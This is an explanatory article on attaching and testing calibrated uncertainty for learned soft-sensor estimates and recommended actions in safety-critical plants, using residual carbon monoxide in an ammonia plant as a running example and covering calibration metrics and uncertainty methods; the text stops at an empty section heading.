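# Calibrated uncertainty for learned process estimates and recommended actions in safety-critical manufacturing

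## What do learned estimators and recommendation systems do in a plant?

A manufacturing plant makes its product by holding temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions within limits. Thermometers and flow meters give readings every few seconds, but many of the quantities that determine whether the product is good, or whether the next unit downstream is damaged, are much harder to measure. Examples are the composition of a gas, the viscosity of a polymer and the thickness of a film on a silicon wafer. Manufacturers use models fitted to past plant records to estimate these quantities from the available readings. Some plants also use software that recommends actions based on these estimates. Where the material is toxic, flammable or under pressure, people who act on such outputs need to know how far off they may be. Research on calibrated uncertainty concerns how to attach a statement of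 confidence to a model's output and how to check that the statement is true.

### Why important quantities go unmeasured

Plants use learned estimators partly because laboratory measurements arrive late. In much of the process industry, information about product quality comes only from a laboratory, every hour or every few hours, according to *An Algorithm for Soft Sensor Development for a Class of Processes*. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) includes data from a debutanizer, a distillation column that removes butane, where the butane reading arrives about 45 minutes late, and from another process where the laboratory reports the fluorine concentration once every 24 hours. Before a result arrives, the plant may have made a lot of material below its quality limit, which it must discard or treat again. It may also have made product purer than the customer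 asked for, which will sell but wastes energy.

Cost also limits what a plant can measure. *Sensor network design for post-combustion CO2 capture plants* (2023) puts the price of a temperature sensor at about 1,000 US dollars and that of a concentration sensor at about 20,000. Some instruments also need constant upkeep, or cannot give stable readings in the conditions inside the equipment. According to *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), semiconductor factories cannot measure every wafer after every step, partly because measuring tools are expensive and have limited throughput. They measure a sample instead and assume that the rest are similar.

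The process state is the set of physical quantities that describe what a process is doing now, whether or not anybody measures them. Lee, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, write it in the usual notation of control engineering:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the control input (a valve opening, a heater power) and $y_k$ the output. The function $f$ describes how the process moves from one step to the next, and $h$ describes how the state appears in the output. Model predictive control, the method that Lee and colleagues review, simulates the process some steps ahead, picks the inputs that minimize an objective function, applies the first of them and repeats. The simulation has to start from $x_k$, but the plant has only sensor readings, so the state must be inferred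 from them. The classical tool is the Kalman filter, which corrects a running estimate with each noisy measurement and in its basic form assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed errors. A learned state estimator also infers the state, but replaces some or all of the equations with a relation fitted to data.

Most learned estimators in industry have a narrower task and are called soft sensors. A soft sensor is a learned or statistical estimator used in place of a slow, costly or missing measurement. It estimates one hard-to-measure variable $y$ from variables $x$ that are easy to measure. (Papers on soft sensors use $x$ for the inputs, where control engineers use it for the state.) In semiconductor plants, soft sensing is called virtual metrology.

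A Mitsubishi Chemical plant that makes polyvinyl alcohol, a polymer for adhesives and films, blends several batches into one lot. It measures viscosity only on the finished lot, some time after the polymerisation that largely determines it. *Machine learning-based prediction of polyvinyl alcohol product viscosity* (Nomura, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on plant records of 824 batches in 140 lots, that estimates this viscosity as soon as polymerisation ends. The best version accounted for about 76% of the variance in the measured values and was off by 0.42 millipascal-seconds on average.

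*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models for semiconductor manufacturing that predict film thickness, etch depth or the width of the finest features from the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and light emission that the processing tool records for each wafer. The research group includes engineers at Samsung Electronics. In the paper's factory data, both the sensor readings and the quantities being predicted drift over months as equipment ages and engineers adjust the process.

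The wait for a measurement is even longer for medicines made in living cells. Reyes, Voyer and colleagues (2025), in *A recurrent neural network for soft sensor development using CHO stable pools*, grew hamster cells that produce the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, a vaccine ingredient. Staff drew samples on ten days of each 17-day run, but the amount of protein was measured only after the run ended. Their network predicts this amount a day ahead from cell counts and continuous readings such as acidity, temperature and oxygen use. The evidence comes from 21 runs in 0.75-litre bench-top vessels, so it shows that the method works in a laboratory but not how well it would work in a factory.

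### Residual carbon monoxide in an ammonia plant

One case serves as the running example. Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, used data from a full-scale ammonia plant, and in particular from what they call its high-low transformer unit. The name and the task fit the stage of an ammonia plant in which carbon monoxide reacts with steam to give hydrogen, the so-called water-gas shift:

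$$\mathrm{CO + H_2O \rightleftharpoons CO_2 + H_2}, \qquad \Delta H = -41.1\ \mathrm{kJ/mol}$$

The reaction gives off heat, so a cooler reactor leaves less carbon monoxide at equilibrium, but it also slows the reaction. Industry therefore uses two stages, though some carbon monoxide always remains. *Physics-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Rare Event Synthesis and Diagnosis* (2026) gives 300 to 550 °C over an iron-chromium catalyst for the first stage and 150 to 230 °C over a copper-zinc catalyst for the second, with cooling in between.

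Carbon monoxide that leaves the shift unit unreacted is a severe poison for the catalyst on which hydrogen and nitrogen later combine into ammonia. To protect that catalyst, the plant converts the remaining carbon monoxide into methane (methanation), which uses up three hydrogen molecules for each molecule of carbon monoxide. Each carbon monoxide molecule would also have yielded one hydrogen molecule in the shift unit, so the plant loses four hydrogen molecules for each one left unreacted.

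The plant has no online reading of outlet carbon monoxide. The laboratory measures it by gas chromatography, which separates a gas sample into its components and measures each, but the result comes too late for timely intervention. The plant does have 26 continuous measurements of flows, inlet gas composition, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. Ma and colleagues trained models to estimate the outlet carbon monoxide from these measurements, using the first 80% of the record for training and the last 20% for testing. The estimates followed the laboratory values well on average, but average accuracy is little help in judging whether to trust a particular estimate.

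Suppose the outlet normally contains 0.30% carbon monoxide by volume and the engineers want to keep the level below 0.40% (both figures are invented).

### Five degrees of authority

The harm a wrong estimate can do depends on how the plant uses it. The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. It distinguishes passive systems, which give recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. That division is sound but coarse, and five degrees of influence separate the cases better.

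| Degree of authority | What happens to the model's output | What can still catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed value | An operator reads it beside the other instruments | The operator; the next laboratory result |
| Advice to an operator | The system proposes a setting, and the operator accepts or rejects it | The operator, given some evidence besides the model |
| Automatic change of set-points | Software changes the targets that ordinary controllers hold | Fixed limits on the change; alarms; later review |
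| Direct control | The output moves valves, heaters or pumps at every control step | Alarms; the separate safety system |
| Part of a safety function | The output helps decide whether the plant shuts down | Relief valves and other last barriers, if there are any |

From advice onwards, the system produces a recommended action, meaning a setting or intervention that it proposes to an operator or passes to a controller. To generate such advice, Nomura and colleagues trained a second model on only those variables that the plant knows or can set before polymerisation. They tried many virtual settings for the last batch of a lot and chose the one whose predicted viscosity was closest to the middle of the target range. The model predicted that this would bring every lot that had missed the range back into it. But the same model was used to choose the settings and predict their results, and nobody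 ran the batches, so an operator who receives such advice has no independent reason to believe it. The second model was also less accurate than the first.

Semiconductor plants routinely change set-points automatically through run-to-run control. After each wafer or lot, software corrects the recipe for the next one. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021) describes how the predicted measurement can replace the physical one in that correction. Similarly, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Slack More, Predict Better* that an estimate of composition lets a distillation plant set the reflux ratio, the share of condensed vapour that it returns to the column.

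The other dataset that Ma and colleagues used, a simulation of penicillin production in a 100,000-litre fermenter, contains a good example of closed-loop control. In 30 of its batches, a soft sensor estimates the concentration of phenylacetic acid, an ingredient of the process, from the light that the broth scatters, and a controller acts on the estimate.

The effect of an error depends on where the system sits on this scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true carbon monoxide content has risen to 0.50% but the model still reports 0.30%, with no sign of doubt. If the plant only displays the estimate, the operator changes nothing for a few hours, until the laboratory result reveals the error. An advisory system may respond to the low estimate by proposing to save steam, which would leave even more carbon monoxide unconverted. The operator could refuse, but the estimate behind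 the proposal looks fine. If software changes the set-point itself, it reduces the steam flow in steps that no person reviews, down to the limit the engineers fixed in advance.

Direct control adds a more serious problem because it can hide the estimate's error. A feedback controller drives the estimate to its target, so the true value settles off target by the amount of the error. If the target is 0.30% and the estimate is 0.20 percentage points too low, the screen shows a steady 0.30% while the outlet stays at 0.50%. CISA has a related concern and advises caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. CISA and its partner agencies want plants to limit active control without a human in the loop and to set thresholds for falling back on systems without AI.

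The last degree involves the safety system, which is separate from ordinary process control. Process control continuously adjusts valves to keep production near its targets. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, and may sit idle for months until a quantity crosses a limit and it must bring the plant to a safe state. Each such task, such as an automatic shutdown, is called a safety function, and the international standard IEC 61508 grades the required reliability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels. Engineers keep the two systems apart so that a single fault cannot both upset the process and disable the protection against the upset. If the carbon monoxide estimate fed both the controller and the shutdown logic, they would no longer be separate, and a single error in the estimate could push the true value up and also keep the shutdown from acting.

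A safety function can also fail by stopping a healthy plant on a confident false alarm, and CISA lists unnecessary downtime and distracted operators among the risks of AI in plants. The agencies say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are less categorical about small predictive models, and report that some modern local controllers already run pre-trained ones for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. Learned models have therefore come closer to the safety end of the scale than the separation of the two systems might suggest.

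Even at the lower end of the scale, a displayed value is harmless only as long as people check it. If the laboratory takes fewer samples because the estimate has been good for a year, the plant is using the estimate in place of some measurements. CISA warns of the same tendency, listing over-reliance and the loss of manual skills as risks.

### What a single number leaves out

Uncertainty about the carbon monoxide estimate has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and variation that more training data would not remove. Repeated chromatograph readings of the same sample differ slightly, and the feed fluctuates in ways that none of the 26 instruments detects. In the vaccine work of Reyes and colleagues, repeated reference measurements of the same protein content vary with a relative standard deviation of 12%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a wrong model, and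 more or better data could reduce it. If the plant has rarely run at half load, the training record contains little data from that condition, and several quite different models may fit the record equally well.

How much of the variation is noise and how much a model can learn depends on the instruments. If a twenty-seventh sensor picked up one of those feed fluctuations, a model could learn part of what was previously noise.

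Ma and colleagues set out the two parts mathematically. They consider many parameter settings $\theta$ for their network, each weighted by how plausible the data $\mathcal{D}$ make it. For inputs $x$, each setting gives a predicted mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. By a standard rule of probability, the variance of the unknown value $y$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\mu_\theta(x)\right]$$

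The first term is the average noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how much the predicted mean varies across the plausible settings, which is epistemic uncertainty. All the settings belong to the same type of network, so if they are all wrong in the same way, their predictions will be similar and the second term will be small despite the error.

In the invented example, the noise at normal load has a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points and the disagreement between models has one of 0.01, so the total is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.032$. At half load the noise is the same, but the disagreement grows to 0.08 and the total to about 0.085. The model's estimate is 0.30% at both loads. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100 is 0.24 to 0.36% at normal load and 0.13 to 0.47% at half load. The chance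 that the outlet has already passed the 0.40% limit is below one in a thousand at normal load and about one in eight at half load.

The point estimate is 0.30% in both situations, so it doesn't show how large the uncertainty is or what kind it is, and the kind determines how to reduce it. At half load, an extra gas sample is worth taking, and a few dozen would let the engineers retrain the model for that regime. At normal load, most of the spread is noise, and reducing it much below 0.03 would require a better instrument rather than more retraining on the same 26 inputs.

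*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) describes a soft sensor in service on a refinery unit that treats heavy distillates with hydrogen. After the feedstock and operating conditions changed, the sensor's estimates departed significantly from the laboratory values. Its formula returns a single temperature with no range around it, so only comparison with the laboratory values could reveal the error.

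## When is a stated uncertainty calibrated, and how is that tested?

A model's stated range can be wrong. If a model puts the outlet carbon monoxide between 0.24 and 0.36% with 95% confidence, one laboratory result outside that range is only weak evidence of an error, since about one in twenty results should fall outside their stated ranges. Testing whether results fall outside at that rate requires a long series of them.

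### What calibration requires

Suppose that for each set of sensor readings $x$ the model returns a whole probability distribution for the laboratory result $y$. Let $F_x(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to a result of $y$ or less, and let the quantile $F_x^{-1}(p)$ be the value below which the result should fall with probability $p$. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define calibration as a long-run match between stated and observed frequencies. For independent cases from one fixed distribution, the match holds if

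$$P\left(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model's stated uncertainty is calibrated when 5% of the results fall below its 5% quantiles, half fall below its medians, and so on for every level. The interval from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile then contains 95% of the results.

The probability in this formula is an average over all the conditions in which the plant runs. Ma and colleagues define calibration more strictly, requiring the stated coverage at every $x$, but their tests, like nearly all tests, check only the average. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every $x$ with intervals narrow enough to be useful.

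Even a model that ignores its inputs can be calibrated on average. Suppose last year's laboratory results followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points (invented figures). A model that ignores all 26 sensors and always reports 0.18 to 0.42% is calibrated as long as this year resembles last year. It is also useless, because it gives the same chance of exceeding the 0.40% limit, about 5%, during an upset as on a quiet day. At normal load, the model in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.032 percentage points, so its interval is about half as wide.

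Calibrated forecasts can still differ in sharpness, which means how narrow the stated intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this in a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps they drew a mean at random and then an observation around it. One forecaster knew the mean each time, while another, whom they call climatological, knew only the long-run distribution. Their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the observations, respectively, so coverage could not distinguish them, but the average widths were 3.29 and 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration must be a condition because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can increase it by narrowing the intervals.

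A less obvious failure occurs when a model makes good estimates but gives them all the same uncertainty. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) points out that a constant uncertainty equal to the model's average error can pass common calibration tests. An operator would then see the same range at full load and at half load, and could not tell which estimate to check with an extra gas sample.

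### Counting hits

The simplest test is empirical coverage, the fraction of $N$ test results $y_i$ that fall inside their stated intervals $[l_i, u_i]$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model is overconfident if coverage is well below the stated level, and its intervals are wider than necessary if coverage is well above it. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) stress in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that the count does not measure interval width. A miss by 0.01 percentage points also counts the same as a miss by 0.20.

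A calibration curve repeats the count at many levels and plots observed against stated coverage, so that a calibrated model gives a straight diagonal. Two numbers summarise the distance from the diagonal. With stated levels $p_1, \dots, p_B$ and observed fractions $\hat{p}_k$, the expected and maximum calibration errors are

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} |\hat{p}_k - p_k|, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \max_k |\hat{p}_k - p_k|$$

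Suppose that intervals stated at 50, 80, 90 and 95% contain 52, 80, 87 and 89% of the results. The ECE is low, at 2.75 percentage points, even though the 95% interval, probably the one on the operator's screen, misses more than twice as often as it should. Of the two measures, only the MCE, at 6 points, reflects the size of this error. On the ammonia data, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.8 points and an MCE of 2.3 for their method with 64 sampled networks, compared with 10.6 and 18.5 for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network.

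Ma and colleagues count hits in central intervals, which does not distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it. The direction matters for carbon monoxide because only an underestimate lets the poison through unnoticed. The probability integral transform (PIT) preserves the direction by recording the probability the model assigned to a result at or below the one that occurred, $u_i = F_{x_i}(y_i)$. If the model estimates 0.30% with a standard deviation of 0.032 and the laboratory finds 0.35%, the PIT value is 0.94. Over many results, a calibrated model gives PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram of these values usually means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a slope that the estimates are biased.

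A good model must have a flat histogram, but a flat histogram does not prove that a model is good. In the simulation of Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster has a flat histogram. Another forecaster randomly shifts each forecast up, shifts it down or makes it too wide. Every one of its forecasts is wrong, but its histogram is nearly flat because the errors cancel.

### Scoring the whole distribution

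Since each of these tests can be passed by a poor model, statisticians also use scores that respond to calibration and sharpness together. A score $S(F, y)$ is a penalty for stating the distribution $F$ when the result is $y$. It is proper if nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating something other than the true distribution $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\left[S(G, Y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\left[S(F, Y)\right]$$

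It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists two common scores with this property. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\log f_x(y)$, where $f_x$ is the model's probability density. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

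The first term grows with the stated spread and the second with the error relative to that spread. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the area between the model's cumulative curve and a step at the actual result, after squaring the gap:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F_x(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same unit as the measurement and reduces to the absolute error if the model gives only a point estimate. Testers average the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over the test set, and lower is better for both. NLL values are hard to interpret on their own because they change with the unit of measurement.

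The two scores can disagree. Take two models that both estimate 0.30%, one with a standard deviation of 0.032 and the other with 0.06, and two possible laboratory results (all invented):

| Stated standard deviation | NLL if the result is 0.30% | NLL if it is 0.50% | CRPS if the result is 0.30% | CRPS if it is 0.50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | −2.52 | 17.01 | 0.007 | 0.182 |
| 0.06 | −1.89 | 3.66 | 0.014 | 0.166 |

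The narrower model needs 22 exact hits to make up for one result of 0.50% under the NLL, but only three under the CRPS. In a test with nine exact hits and one such miss, the narrow model therefore scores better on the CRPS and the wide one on the NLL. For a normal distribution, the NLL grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it when the miss is large. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) rates the log score as more sensitive to outliers in the normal case, though the CRPS is not robust either. According to *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023), the NLL tends to favour underconfident models over overconfident ones. That preference is arguably right for the ammonia plant, unless the 0.50% result was a laboratory error.

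Only the true distribution is sure to rank first under every strictly proper score. The ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes. Calibration errors and proper scores can also rank models differently on industrial data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CSVE*, estimated the silicon content of molten iron from 105 blast-furnace variables. Of four methods, all recalibrated, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE but the largest prediction errors and the worst NLL. In a similar case in *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021), the model with the lower ECE (0.029 against 0.044) predicted standard deviations about twice as large and had a worse CRPS (0.77 against 0.49).

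Wibbeke and colleagues studied this disagreement by training ensembles of neural networks on 16 real datasets and comparing their metrics before and after four kinds of recalibration. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a developer could claim success by choosing the right metric. They also took artificial predictions with perfect calibration and shrank every stated standard deviation by 10%. For a normal distribution, this lowers the true coverage of a 95% interval to about 92%. Metrics based on coverage nearly always detected the change, but the proper scores generally moved by less than the researchers' 3% threshold. A plant that wants to detect such a change should therefore not rely on the NLL or the CRPS alone. It seems safest to choose the metrics before the test and to report coverage, average width and one proper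 score together.

### Start-up hidden in the average

All these numbers can look good while the model fails in exactly the conditions where the plant needs it. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 laboratory results, 960 from steady running and 40 from start-ups, when temperatures are still moving:

| Regime | Results | Inside the 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 960 | 926 | 96.5% |
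| Start-up | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall coverage is exactly as stated, but during start-up the true value falls outside the interval two times in five. Start-up contributes only 4% of the results, so slightly wide intervals in steady running offset those misses in the overall figure.

One common remedy is to sort test cases into bins by their stated uncertainty and check each bin. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) compares the square root of the mean stated variance in each bin with the root mean squared error, and averages the relative differences. (Users of Kalman filters make a related consistency check.) Wibbeke and colleagues count the ENCE among their two most dependable metrics because it detected most of the predictions they had deliberately spoiled. But *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*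 (2025) cautions that binned estimates are still not perfectly local. They might not help at all in the start-up example, because if the stated uncertainty is as small during start-up as in steady running, the 40 bad cases fall into the same bins as hundreds of good ones.

The plant therefore has to group results by operating regime, such as start-up, half load or the weeks after a catalyst change. It should choose the groups before seeing the results, since among twenty groups one or two will look poor by chance. The groups must also depend only on what the plant knew when the model made its estimate. If engineers pick out the cases where the laboratory later found more than 0.40%, even a perfectly calibrated model's intervals will seem to contain the true value too rarely, because those cases include a disproportionate share of its underestimates.

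### How many results are enough?

Coverage measured on a finite test set is itself an estimate. With $N$ independent results and true coverage $c$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

for 100 results and 95% coverage, or about 2.2 percentage points. A calibrated model will thus typically score anywhere from 91 to 99 hits. A model whose true coverage is only 90% still gets 92 or more about one time in three. A strict pass mark doesn't solve this, since a calibrated model would fall short of 95 hits nearly four times in ten. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, describe the same problem for process capability, a measure of how well a product's variation fits its specification. When the true capability sits exactly at the threshold, the estimate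 from a sample passes about half the time.

Plant data are rarely independent, which makes matters worse. An unmeasured change in the feed may last a day, and every sample from that day may then fall outside its interval. Suppose successive hits have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ that decays as $\rho^k$ for results $k$ steps apart, as in a first-order autoregressive series. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the average by about $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho) = 9$, so the effective number of results is

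$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 100 \times \frac{0.2}{1.8} \approx 11$$

The standard error triples to about 6.5 percentage points. In the simplest process with these properties, where the chance of a hit depends only on the previous result, the probability that a miss follows another miss is 81%. Misses then come in runs of about five, and many test periods contain no misses. A calibrated model would score 100 hits out of 100 in about 35% of such tests, compared with 0.6% if the results were independent. Hitting 100 out of 100 is therefore weak evidence either that the intervals are too wide or that they are safe.

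To get back to a standard error of 2.2 points, the plant would need about 900 results, or 150 days at six samples a day. Sampling more often within the same period helps less than the increase in sample count implies, because samples closer together are more alike. Gneiting and colleagues note that dependence often hinders formal tests, and they plot the autocorrelation of the PIT values to see how strong it is. The 40 start-up results in the example may come from only five start-ups, in which case the evidence is closer to five independent results than to 40.

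The same caution applies to small differences between published methods. On the ammonia data, a rival method with four sampled networks had a lower ECE than the method Ma and colleagues propose (0.6 against 0.9 percentage points) but a worse NLL. The spread they report comes from five training runs scored on the same last fifth of the record, so it does not include the variation due to which laboratory results happened to fall in that period.

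### Later data and an imperfect truth

Test data should come from after the training period, as they do in the ammonia study, ideally with a gap long enough for the correlation between the two sets to become negligible. If engineers shuffle the record before splitting it, a test result from noon may fall between training results from 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The model then only has to interpolate, and its errors look smaller than they will be in service, where no later results are available. Intervals that match these errors will be too narrow once the model runs.

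Data used to adjust the intervals need the same care. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend running the final check on data used for neither training nor recalibration. Ma, Chen and colleagues kept their 10,000 blast-furnace samples in chronological order for this reason, but took the calibration data from three short segments between stretches of training data. Those segments probably resemble the training data more than the test period does, so the adjusted intervals could be somewhat too narrow. A plant can avoid this by training on the oldest data, calibrating on the next stretch and testing on the latest.

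Finally, the laboratory result used as the truth has its own error. Suppose that the chromatograph's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points and is independent of the model's error. If the laboratory results vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.032, the gas content varies around it by only $\sqrt{0.032^2 - 0.02^2} \approx 0.025$. A 95% interval for the gas content is then narrower than one for the laboratory result, and only about 87% of laboratory results would fall inside it. A tester who ignored the laboratory error would call this correct interval overconfident. An interval that covers 95% of the laboratory results would cover the gas content about 99% of the time. The plant therefore has to specify whether the interval is for the gas content or the laboratory result. Ma and colleagues count measurement error as part of the data noise, so their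 intervals are for the laboratory result.

A constant laboratory error is more dangerous than random scatter. If a faulty reference gas makes every reading 0.03 points too low, the model learns the error from its training data, and the test data contain the same error. Every metric in this section could then be excellent, and only a second instrument or an independent reference sample would reveal the problem.

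Sometimes the reference values used to test coverage are partly estimated, not measured. In the penicillin study, Ma and colleagues fitted smooth curves through the laboratory measurements to get a value for each light-scattering spectrum, recorded every 12 minutes. The values between measurements add no independent information about the broth, so the number of scored points overstates the evidence for the stated coverage.

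## How does a model produce an uncertainty for its own estimate?

To produce an uncertainty, a model must estimate both the noise in the laboratory results and the differences between the predictions of models that fit the same data. Learning the noise takes only a small change to the training. The differences between predictions are harder to estimate because nobody has trained the other models, and existing methods vary mainly in how they approximate these differences.

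### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process averages over all candidate functions exactly. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, a formula for how strongly the outlet values at two operating points should vary together before any data arrive. This link usually weakens with the distance between the points. Given $N$ laboratory results $\mathbf{y}$ (with their mean subtracted) and a noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the prediction at a new point $x_*$ is a normal distribution with

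$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \sigma_n^2 + k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points, and the vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the kernel values between the new point and each training point. In the variance, $\sigma_n^2$ is the aleatoric part. The rest is epistemic, and it starts at $k(x_*,x_*)$ and shrinks as results accumulate nearby. Suppose the epistemic standard deviation starts at 0.08 percentage points and the noise standard deviation is 0.03 (invented figures). Far from any data, the total standard deviation is 0.085, as at half load in the running example. Nine results at the same operating point reduce the epistemic part to 0.01 and the total to 0.032, as at normal load.

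The accuracy of these figures depends on the kernel. Once the engineer has fixed it, the variance does not depend on the measured values $\mathbf{y}$, so the interval does not widen where the estimates have been poor. The method also requires a lot of computation for long records, since 10,000 results give a matrix with 100 million entries.

### A network that predicts its own noise

A neural network can output a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$ for the noise as well as a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same score that testers use. At any one point, this loss is lowest when the stated variance equals the squared error there. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large network can fit every training result exactly, noise included, and the loss then keeps falling as the stated variances shrink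 towards zero. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the training data and 0.03 on new data (invented figures), a network that learned its noise from the training errors would give 95% intervals that contain only about 49% of new results.

Jordahn and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the mean first, then freeze it and fit the variance on held-out data. They compute the variance from the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that matters only for the noise. For example, knowing about a feed disturbance that makes carbon monoxide erratic without shifting its average does not help predict the mean. For one property in a molecular data set, 200 held-out cases, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough for this method to beat networks trained to predict the mean and variance together. Jordahn and colleagues also found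 that the jointly trained networks often ranked their variances correctly and got only the scale wrong, which a single correction factor can fix.

A mean-and-variance network has no separate term for disagreement between models. Its variance covers all the error left by its mean prediction, and the network treats all of that error as noise.

### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Multivariable Regression for Material Property Prediction* (2023), random starting weights and the randomness of training lead the networks to different solutions. Each member can also have its own variance output, as in *Identifying contributors to supply chain outcomes in a multi-echelon setting* (2023), where an ensemble predicts a quality score for a multi-stage production line. The $M$ members then combine into one distribution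 with mean $\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m$ and variance

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

This is the law of total variance, the variance formula given earlier, with an average over $M$ networks replacing the average over all plausible parameter settings. It holds because the mean square of $y$ under network $m$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the aleatoric and epistemic terms.

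Suppose five networks estimate 0.18, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.42% carbon monoxide at half load, each with a noise of 0.03 percentage points. Their average is 0.30%. Their disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.08 percentage points, and combining it with the noise gives a total uncertainty of 0.085 percentage points. With only five networks, the disagreement typically has a random error of about a third of its value.

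An ensemble's disagreement and noise terms can both mislead. *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2022), a study of industrial control, uses the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty but cites recent arguments that the two need not match. *Bayesian Optimized Deep Ensemble for Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Neural Networks* (Abulawi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained ensembles on noise-free simulations of a sodium-cooled reactor, so the noise term should have been close to zero. In a manually tuned ensemble, noise still accounted for most of the estimated uncertainty. In an automatically optimised one, the noise term was close to zero and the total uncertainty was about four times lower. Presumably the first ensemble's variance outputs had included errors from poorly tuned networks. In a plant, the same mistake could lead engineers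 to buy better instruments when the model needs improving.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of estimates from a single network. During training, the software switches off a random selection of units at each step. It keeps doing so when the network is in use, runs the same sensor readings through it $n$ times and treats the $n$ estimates as if they came from an ensemble. The spread depends heavily on the fraction of units switched off. If the developer fixes that fraction in advance, the spread may not shrink as the plant collects more laboratory results, even though epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data.

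### Approximating the posterior

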